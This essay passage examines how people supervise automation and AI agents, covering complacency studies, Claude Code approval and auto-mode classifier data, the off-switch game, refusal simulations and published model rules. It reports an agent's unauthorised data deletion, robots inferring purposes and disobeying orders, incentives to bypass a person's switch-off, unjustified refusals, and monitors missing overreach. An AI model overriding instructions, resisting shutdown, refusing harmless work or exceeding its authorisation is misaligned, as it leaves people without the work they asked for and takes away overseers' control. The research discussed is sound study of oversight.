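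Separate backups can restore some of what undo cannot. They protect against a mistaken deletion only if the same command cannot delete them too, which is why a copy in the same volume did not help PocketOS. The older the backup, the more data is lost. A company that makes a separate copy every night loses at most about a day of bookings, whereas restoring the copy Crane could find would have left his customers without three months of bookings. The owner also needs to know that the copies exist and how to restore them.

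Undo is much harder when other people have acted on the result. Interlisp could reverse an old edit because the programmer's later edits usually did not depend on it. If an agent wrongly cancels a car booking and another customer reserves the car an hour later, restoring the first booking leaves two customers with one car. Undo and backups also can't recall an e-mail that an agent has sent or a password it has published. Protection against mistakes like these has to come beforehand, by requiring confirmation or withholding permission.

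## Why operators do not step in

Asking an operator to confirm an action protects against a wrong guess only if the operator notices the error. Operators often don't, and one possible reason is a second feedback loop, between the operator and the machine. When a machine executes commands reliably, its operator may start to check less and give shorter commands. Shorter commands leave more room for error, and an operator who checks less catches the next error later.

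A delay in catching errors can make them much worse. Suppose a fault affects every action from some moment on, and the operator checks a random fraction c of the actions. The operator finds the fault after 1/c actions on average, which is two actions when checking half of them and 20 when checking 5%. In a loop with a gain of 1.27, like the booksellers', a disturbance grows 1.6-fold in two trips around the loop and 119-fold in 20.

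Catching an error can slow this second loop, because the operator will probably check more carefully for a while. Errors that nobody notices do not slow it. The loop is only a hypothesis, and some parts of it have much better evidence than others.

### The job that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can worsen the problems with its human operators. She pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Operators must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

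Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a heating controller with an integral term would make up for a slowly failing boiler until the controller's output reached its maximum.

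Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for months may therefore start an oscillation while trying to stop a fault. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, which is the mismatch of time scales Wiener described.

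If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, an operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge thought operators could judge only whether the results seemed acceptable.

### Does reliable automation make people check less?

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first experimental evidence that "complacency" about automation affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation did several jobs at once while automation monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice when the automation missed something. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures.

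This fits the hypothesis, since participants seem to have kept checking the automation when its reliability varied and checked it less when its reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. They could monitor the automation, but neglected it when they had other things to do. This doesn't refute Bainbridge, because failures in a laboratory have to be fairly frequent for researchers to measure detection, while a real plant may go months without one.

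In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss an event because the machine did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a simulated flight task, they gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect aid, and others the same instruments without the aid. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it missed the event more often than those without it. Participants with the aid also followed it when it contradicted instruments that were always right.

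Checking does not decline in every setting. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that only some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state is all affect monitoring. They also described the opposite problem, in which people stop using a good system because of its false alarms.

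### Does more automation make its failures worse?

If operators check more capable machines less, they should also cope worse when those machines fail. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine with a low degree of automation might only filter information, while one with a high degree chooses an action and carries it out.

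The meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment and correlated those ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work, −0.34 for work that people had to take over after a failure, and −0.29 for awareness of the situation. More automation therefore tended to help until it failed, and then to hurt. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, as AI agents do. These correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, and give little indication of how much worse people performed.

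Few of the 18 experiments resembled real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The operators followed procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off, and on their measure, the operators' awareness improved with more automation.

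Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this did not properly test the prediction, which concerns failures of the automation itself. In the simulator, a valve failed to close while the computer support kept working, and working support might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness measure captured which readings mattered but not what they were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch when the level of automation was higher.

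The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study is not strong evidence against the trade-off. But the trade-off may still not apply to experts in complex plants. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included no studies of such experts, and they call the question open.

### Is "complacency" the right word?

Checking less can be a sensible decision. As with DWIM's questions, a check is worthwhile only when the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. If a check costs $1 and catching an error saves $500, checking is worthwhile when one action in 100 is wrong, but not when one in 1,000 is. An operator who has seen a thousand correct actions has good reason to think that errors are rare. An experiment in which people miss a failure therefore doesn't show complacency unless they also checked less than they should have by this calculation. Operators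 can get the calculation wrong if the possible loss changes without their noticing, such as when an agent moves from a test database to a live one.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) objects more broadly to treating people as unreliable machine parts. It argues that designs never match real working conditions exactly, and that systems mostly work because people adapt to fill the gap. Researchers who learn mainly from accidents will overlook this. Blaming "complacency" can also hide other reasons why people failed to intervene. Knight Capital's staff ignored e-mails that nobody had designed as alerts, and the 737 MAX crews did repeatedly intervene against a program whose actions the cockpit did not identify.

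### What people approve

AI agents have produced much larger datasets on supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) it put the figure at 97%. These rates are weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless.

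In a more informative experiment from the later article, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. The command would not run even if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides instead of the user.

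| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that uneventful approvals reduce checking. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. Because testers missed about five in six even early in a session, declining attention explains only a small part of the problem, unless they brought the habit from earlier work.

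Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Surveys of working developers have nevertheless had similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

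Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Reading the finished code carefully can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

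Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither followed the same people over time.

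### Do commands become briefer?

The evidence that trust makes commands briefer is much weaker. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that one prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The average was about 5 when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert.

Experts therefore get more work from each command, but Anthropic did not report whether their commands were shorter. They may well be longer, because the model's ratings of expertise were based partly on how precise the directions were. The ratings also measured knowledge of the task, which is different from experience with the agent. For now, this part of the loop is a plausible guess.

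### Approving more and interrupting more

Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience, they approve more automatically but also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, up from 5% (a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users did so more often. Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

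Someone who answers a prompt every ten seconds has little time to consider whether the agent is solving the right problem. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary.

But the rise in interruptions may be smaller than it looks, because turns can contain different amounts of work. If new users' turns contained 5 actions and experienced users' turns 12, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. This is only an illustration, because those numbers of actions come from Anthropic's ratings of task expertise. Still, a higher rate per turn doesn't prove closer supervision. People may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks or have learnt to recognise mistakes sooner.

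Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated in other ways. In 48 of 77 comparisons between the freedom developers gave agents in an activity and their approval of a type of action, developers who gave more freedom also approved actions without close review more often. More freedom was not linked to the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. These results count against the idea that experienced supervisors generally replace one kind of care with another, although the survey did not measure how well people interrupted agents.

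Whether interrupting works depends on how quickly the mistake happens. The developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Such mistakes often develop over many actions, so someone watching has time to stop them. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and interrupting afterwards would not have undone it.

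### What helps

Showing operators fewer prompts should leave them more attention for each one, but this helps only if dangerous actions still trigger a prompt. Letting users write the rules may not ensure that. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

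The information in a prompt may matter more than how often the prompt appears. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference shows that they do not approve everything by reflex. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, which is often impossible with a single command. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The reason may only be that careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs.

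*Hedwig* (2026) proposes an agent that learns from a developer's responses when to ask and explains why it is asking. The explanation seems useful, but if a tired developer approves everything, the agent may learn to ask less often, which gives the developer even fewer chances to notice an error. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

A display can show an operator what a machine is doing or is about to do, and let them compare a reading with its target value. But Bainbridge recognised that operators won't keep watching it if the automation rarely fails. She recommended alarms, and automation that fails obviously. She also warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. To preserve skills, she suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or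 practise on a simulator.

Bainbridge thought that operators could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening, but that failures within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. Delaying an irreversible step, such as a deletion, gives people time to stop it by hand. As with Railway's 48-hour delay, this helps only if somebody checks before the time runs out.

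The experiment with testers suggests that an automatic check may be the best option available when people have too little time or attention. But in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

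Automatic checks also recreate the monitoring job Bainbridge described. If they block most dangerous actions, fewer get through, and people have even less reason to watch for them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may not have followed the work for hours. That prompt needs to explain what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier stopped it, because the user may have no other way to judge the next command.

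## Should a machine obey an order or infer its purpose?

If operators seldom check, it matters a lot how the machine handles a command that is badly worded or should not have been given. Executing the command literally carries out the mistake, while inferring its purpose may correct the mistake or introduce a new one. Boeing and Airbus resolved a narrow version of this choice differently, but it arises in almost everything a user asks an AI agent to do.

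### The case for doing as told

A literal machine is predictable, so its operator and everyone who works nearby can tell from the command what will happen. People also learn to control a machine by seeing the same input produce the same result. The Gripen's pilot lost control partly because the aircraft stopped responding to the stick as he had learnt to expect.

A literal machine is also easier to test. Knight Capital's router had one right total for each customer's order, so a simple program could have compared the router's actual total with the right one. When a machine interprets commands, the right output also depends on who gave the command and in what circumstances. If engineers want to test 50 commands, and the best response to each depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the situation, they have 50 × 2¹⁰ = 51,200 cases to check instead of 50, and people will disagree about the right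 answer to some of them.

Literal execution also makes responsibility clearer. If a literal machine does harm, investigators can compare its actions with the command. If the machine departed from the command, that suggests its maker was at fault, and if the command was wrong, that suggests its author was. When a machine interprets commands, there is a third possibility, that the command was reasonable and the machine worked as built but inferred the wrong purpose. Even literal execution doesn't always settle who was responsible. MCAS executed a rule literally, and investigators from several countries still disagreed about how much the pilots had contributed to the Ethiopian crash.

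### The case for working out what was meant

The main argument against literal execution is that nobody can write a complete command. Someone who asks a household robot for coffee doesn't add that the robot should not take the cup from a guest's hand or leave the gas on. The list of such restrictions has no end, and a literal machine can apply only the ones its designers thought of.

People also give commands by mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The car may receive the same signal in both cases, and then a rule based only on that signal will produce the wrong response in one of them.

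Wiener thought the difficulty went deeper than mistakes in commands. He compared automation to slavery, which he considered both cruel and self-contradictory. Slaveholders want slaves who are submissive but also intelligent enough to help them, yet "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes.

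This passage claims first that an intelligent servant will sometimes see something better to do than what the master ordered, and second that intelligence gives the servant power over the master. The danger of that power depends on what the servant wants, and Wiener's philosophers had every reason to want something different from what their masters wanted. The first claim applies even to a servant who wants only what the master wants, and Milli and colleagues proved a version of it.

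### A robot that weighs its orders

Their model has a human supervisor and a robot, which can be any automated system. Both are working for the same results, but only the supervisor knows how much each result is worth. Each round goes as follows:

1. The supervisor looks at the situation and orders one of the available actions.
2. The robot uses this order and all the earlier ones to estimate what the supervisor values.
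3. The robot carries out the action that scores highest on its estimate, whether or not the supervisor ordered it.

An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. For a hotel booking, the features might be price and distance, and the robot must estimate the weight the supervisor gives each. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The full model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions made with some facts hidden. Milli and colleagues mostly study a simpler version, in which the situation in each round does not depend on what happened before.

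The supervisor is "noisily rational", which means that better actions are more likely to be ordered but mistakes happen. The probability of ordering action *a* is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(b)/β)

where Q(a) is the action's true value, the sum covers every available action *b*, and β measures how error-prone the supervisor is. If two actions differ in value by 5, a supervisor with a β of 1 orders the better one 99% of the time, and a supervisor with a β of 5 does so 73% of the time. As β approaches zero, the mistakes disappear. The formula makes costly mistakes much rarer than trivial ones, which suits a considered decision better than a typing error. A finger that slips is as likely to add a zero to an order for shares as to a page number.

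Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an ideal robot, which combines its prior knowledge correctly with the supervisor's orders, does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so picking the option with the highest expected value cannot be worse on average than obeying. The paper also proves that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the supervisor never makes a mistake, so what Wiener called complete intelligence and complete subservience can go together only under such a supervisor.

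As orders accumulate, the ideal robot's estimate approaches the truth, and the robot ends up obeying only the orders that are best. An error-prone supervisor gains more from such a robot in the long run, but has to wait longer for the gain because each order carries less information.

The theorem compares averages, and it assumes that the robot's model of the supervisor is right.

### One order, two possible errands

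Suppose a delivery robot can make one trip. Its supervisor needs either medicine (purpose A) or a parcel (purpose B), and the robot can go to the pharmacy (action x) or the post office (action y).

| Action | Value if the supervisor needs medicine (A) | Value if the supervisor needs the parcel (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy (x) | 10 | 0 |
| Post office (y) | 0 | 8 |

From past experience, the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 for medicine and 0.1 for the parcel, and it takes β to be 5. The supervisor orders it to the post office. It then calculates as follows:

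1. A supervisor who needs medicine would give this order by mistake with probability 1 / (e² + 1) = 0.119.
2. A supervisor who needs the parcel would give it with probability e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1) = 0.832.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the supervisor needs the parcel is now (0.1 × 0.832) / (0.1 × 0.832 + 0.9 × 0.119) = 0.44.
4. The pharmacy is therefore worth 0.56 × 10 = 5.6, and the post office 0.44 × 8 = 3.5.

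The robot disobeys and goes to the pharmacy, as it would have done whatever the supervisor ordered. Over many such days it averages 9.0, because the supervisor needs medicine nine times out of ten, while a robot that always obeys averages 8.6. This advantage of 0.4 is what the theorem guarantees. But on the days when the supervisor needs the parcel, the first robot never fetches it, even though 83% of the orders on those days are correct.

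Suppose the robot's starting probabilities are wrong, and the supervisor needs the parcel as often as the medicine. After the same order, the true probability of the parcel is 0.87. Obeying is worth 7.0 and disobeying 1.25. Averaged over both possible orders, blind obedience earns 7.7 and the robot earns 5.0. Compared with blind obedience, the robot gains 0.4 a day if its assumption is right and loses 2.7 if it is wrong. If these were the only two possibilities, the designers would need to be about 87% sure of the assumption before letting the robot disobey.

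The robot's estimate of how error-prone the supervisor is matters just as much. The next table keeps the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and changes only β.

| β | Mistaken "post office" orders from a supervisor who needs medicine | Probability of the parcel after the order | Value of the pharmacy | Value of the post office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.94 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.44 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
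| 10 | 26.9% | 0.22 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

A robot that assumes a β of 5 will therefore ignore good orders from a careful supervisor whose β is 2.

With a β of 5, repeating the order "post office" raises the probability of the parcel to 0.84, and the robot goes. But this calculation treats the two orders as independent, and a supervisor who has misread a calendar will make the same mistake twice. Supervisors would also learn that one order isn't enough. If they began to repeat every order, a repeated order would be no stronger evidence than a single one. The model leaves out this change in behavior because its supervisor gives orders as if the robot were not interpreting them.

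Milli and colleagues also examine a simpler robot that uses a maximum likelihood estimate. It ignores prior probabilities and adopts whatever preferences make the supervisor's orders most probable. In the example, the order "post office" is more probable from someone who needs the parcel (0.832) than from someone who needs medicine (0.119), so this robot obeys. They prove that if any robot of the inferring type would follow a supervisor's first order, this one would too. Its actions stay the same if it has the wrong β, because changing β scales all the estimated weights equally without changing how the actions rank.

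In the example, this robot gives up the advantage of 0.4 to avoid the loss of 2.7. That seems worthwhile for a machine that has just started working with its supervisor.

### What the robot leaves out

More orders can correct a robot's wrong starting probability, but they cannot make up for a feature missing from its model. Suppose a booking robot considers only price and distance. Three hotels cost $100, $150 and $200 a night and are 1, 2 and 3 kilometres away. The middle hotel is halfway between the others on both features, so no weighting of price and distance can make it the single best choice. A supervisor who uses a wheelchair orders the robot to book it because it is the only one with a step-free entrance. The robot cannot represent that reason, so it treats the order as a mistake, however often the supervisor repeats it.

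Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models had the wrong features, using ten available actions, ten features, a β of 2 and randomly drawn supervisor preferences. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features still did better than a blindly obedient one, and was more obedient than a robot with exactly the right features. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. The researchers conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

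They also propose a test that lets a robot detect that its model is missing something:

1. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order. In the simulation this lasted ten rounds.
2. For each of these orders, the robot calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it ever received, using the maximum likelihood estimate.
3. It works out the share of orders that it would have obeyed.
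4. If the share is close to 1, the robot starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

The test works because a robot with the right features should be able to explain almost any single order with some set of preferences. If it would have followed only six of the first ten orders, the other four probably reflect something it cannot represent. In the simulations, robots that used the test did better when features were missing and just as well when the robot had all of them.

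The test misses some errors, however. It would not reveal the delivery robot's wrong starting probabilities, because the maximum likelihood estimate does not use them and both errands make sense. Nor would it reveal a feature that didn't matter during the first ten rounds. If an agent's early jobs all involve test data, it cannot tell from its supervisor's orders that live data needs more care. With very few features, the test also raises false alarms, though these at least lead to more obedience. If price is the only feature, only the cheapest and the most expensive hotel can be best, so an order for any other hotel looks inexplicable.

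Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. The case for obedience is somewhat stronger than the paper's mathematics suggests, because the mathematics includes only the value of each action and omits the benefit of being able to plan around a predictable robot.

### Letting a person switch it off

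A command to stop is a special case, because people often give it when they think the machine's estimate is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Milli's three co-authors wrote with Pieter Abbeel, examines when a robot that serves a person has reason to accept being switched off. The robot moves first and can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off.

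A simple version shows how the incentive works. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the person decide is worth

p(1 − e) × 10 − (1 − p)e × 10 = 10(p − e)

If p is above one half, acting looks better than switching off. The robot then does best to let the person decide whenever e is below 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot is. The table assumes the person is wrong 10% of the time.

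| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 |

The robot has an incentive to let people switch it off because it is uncertain about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* therefore recommends designing machines that remain uncertain.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem with "nature" moving first to set the action's value, and emphasizes how finely the robot's uncertainty must be balanced. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the person makes mistakes, has less incentive to allow the switch-off, while one that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use. For example, a robot that asked before every step of cleaning a kitchen might take up more of its owner's time than doing the cleaning would.

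Milli and colleagues object that the game treats the robot's uncertainty as given. In practice a robot learns from people's behaviour, so its uncertainty shrinks, while their error rate may stay the same. As it learns, the robot may move from the first row of the table to the last, where it has reason to bypass the person.

This would be an improvement for an ideal robot, but the probability in the formula is only the robot's estimate. If the robot calculates 0.95 when the true probability is 0.60, it acts at once and earns 2 on average, when letting the person decide would have earned 5. Uncertainty therefore gives people the least protection when the robot is confidently wrong, even though they need the switch most then. This is a good reason to make the robot obey stop commands as a fixed rule, whatever it calculates.

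A fixed rule that machines must obey orders to stop or give up control can also be unsafe. The order can be a mistake, as when a child switches a self-driving car to manual driving, and some machines, such as aircraft in flight, cannot safely stop at once.

### Robots that say no

The robots in these models either do what people want or silently do something else. A real machine can also refuse, explain why or ask a question, all of which leave the decision with a person.

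Suppose the supervisor in the delivery example always answers questions correctly. By the robot's original estimate, asking is worth 0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × 8 = 9.1, minus any loss from asking, compared with 5.6 for going straight to the pharmacy. The robot should ask if that loss is less than 3.5. If its starting probabilities are wrong and the two errands are equally common, asking is worth 8.25 before the loss, compared with 7.0 for obeying and 1.25 for disobeying. The robot would still ask despite its faulty model, and the answer would correct the fault. Asking therefore protects against some of the errors that make independent action dangerous, as long as the robot is uncertain enough to ask.

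*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) uses a simulation to study refusals. For each command from a simulated person, a robot receives an imprecise estimate of the risk. It can comply, refuse in any of four styles, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. Asking for clarification halves the random error in its next risk estimate. Each refusal or accident changes the person's trust and mood.

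The researchers compared simple rules with policies trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes over many attempts. The table gives three of the results. "Harm" is the share of risky commands that the robot carried out with harmful results, and trust runs from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Harm | Refusals per episode | Refusals that were justified | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
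| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0.16 |
| Refuse above a fixed risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.26 |
| Trained policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.98 |

The harm from always complying depends on how often the simulation makes a risky command end badly, so it doesn't measure the danger of obedient robots in general. Comparing the other two policies is more useful. The trained policy nearly eliminated harm but made about four unjustified refusals per episode, while the fixed rule made about one.

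Kuzmenko and Shvai then tested four kinds of trained robot with unfamiliar simulated people and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. Under normal conditions, these robots had refused 14 to 17 times per episode and caused harm on less than 2% of risky commands. In these tests, they refused 26 to 31 times per episode but caused harm on 8% to 11% of risky commands, because they were worse at judging when to refuse. Average trust fell from at least 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.58.

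Removing the options to ask or to suggest an alternative also made the robot perform much worse. Under normal conditions it refused almost as often as before, 13.0 times per episode instead of 14.2, but harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of necessary refusals it made with the share of its refusals that were necessary, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This supports the calculation for the delivery robot, although in both cases the value of asking depends on built-in assumptions about how much an answer helps.

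The trust figures come partly from a survey of 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine. Each read ten short scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate above its weight limit, and rated the robot's response. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. All ten requests were clearly risky, so the survey shows that people welcome a refusal when the danger is obvious, but it did not measure how much trust a robot loses by refusing a harmless request. That loss may matter more for AI agents, since most of what people ask of them is harmless.

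### The rules developers have written

Developers of AI models now publish rules for how their models should treat instructions. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September, and Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude in January.

OpenAI and Microsoft both rank their own documents first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that neither businesses nor users can override Microsoft's requirements for human control.

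All three companies reject purely literal reading. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case. But the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry e-mail, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

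OpenAI also limits whose purposes its models should infer. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. A model that did so could justify ignoring almost any instruction.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the Spec's examples. Three of them involve an agent acting for a user:

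| Instruction | Complication | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means | The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers | Admit failure and ask whether to pay, without inventing a death |
| Pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 without asking | The supplier's bank details have changed | Stop before paying |
| Book a business trip within agreed limits of $4,000 and 24 hours | An action outside the limits would benefit the user | Stay within the limits |

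In these examples, the user's purpose can narrow what the instruction permits but cannot widen it. It excludes lying from "by any means" and a likely fraud from permission to pay bills, but it does not justify going over the budget for a good bargain at $4,100. This is sensible because a model that wrongly narrows its permission usually causes a delay, while one that wrongly widens it may do something irreversible. The rule would have prohibited the deletion at PocketOS, which nobody had authorised.

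thezvi's review criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. That is true of the invented death. The budget example is harder, because many human assistants would spend the extra $100 and expect thanks.

The rules also cover when a model should ask for confirmation. If a user has told ChatGPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a chocolate dessert, OpenAI wants the model to check once, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user orders cupcakes for a child's class, the model should not ask, because the earlier instruction wasn't meant to cover that. The reviewer would prefer to let users make their earlier instructions harder to override.

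OpenAI wants models to show the assumptions behind a guess even when they don't ask the user about them. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a preference for predictable hours the user mentioned earlier, if it shows that it has done so and lets the user correct it. This takes less time than asking a question but works only if the user reads the explanation. Anthropic's constitution advises pausing for confirmation mainly before potentially destructive actions, when a question is most likely to be worth the delay.

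The three companies want their models to follow orders much more literally when the order is to stop. OpenAI wants its models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and to state any disagreement openly. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft's models must not resist correction or shutdown, and must fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it. Anthropic lets Claude object to an instruction or decline to take part, but not undermine people's legitimate efforts to stop it. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, which avoids the weakness in the off-switch game.

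Even an order to stop needs some interpretation. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test Microsoft plans to run, which checks whether a model that has to stop a file transfer does so without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. A user might well want those steps undone, but undoing them is a new action nobody ordered, and it could delete the only good copy of a file. Stopping can also leave a job half finished, so the model should report what it has and has not done.

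Written rules do not remove the problem of interpretation, because a model must interpret them too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that made principles in developers' rules conflict, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities. The requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would meet such conflicts far less often. But people who write rules, like people who give orders, cannot foresee every situation. OpenAI acknowledges this by asking models to read its own document in the same way, considering its purpose as well as its words.

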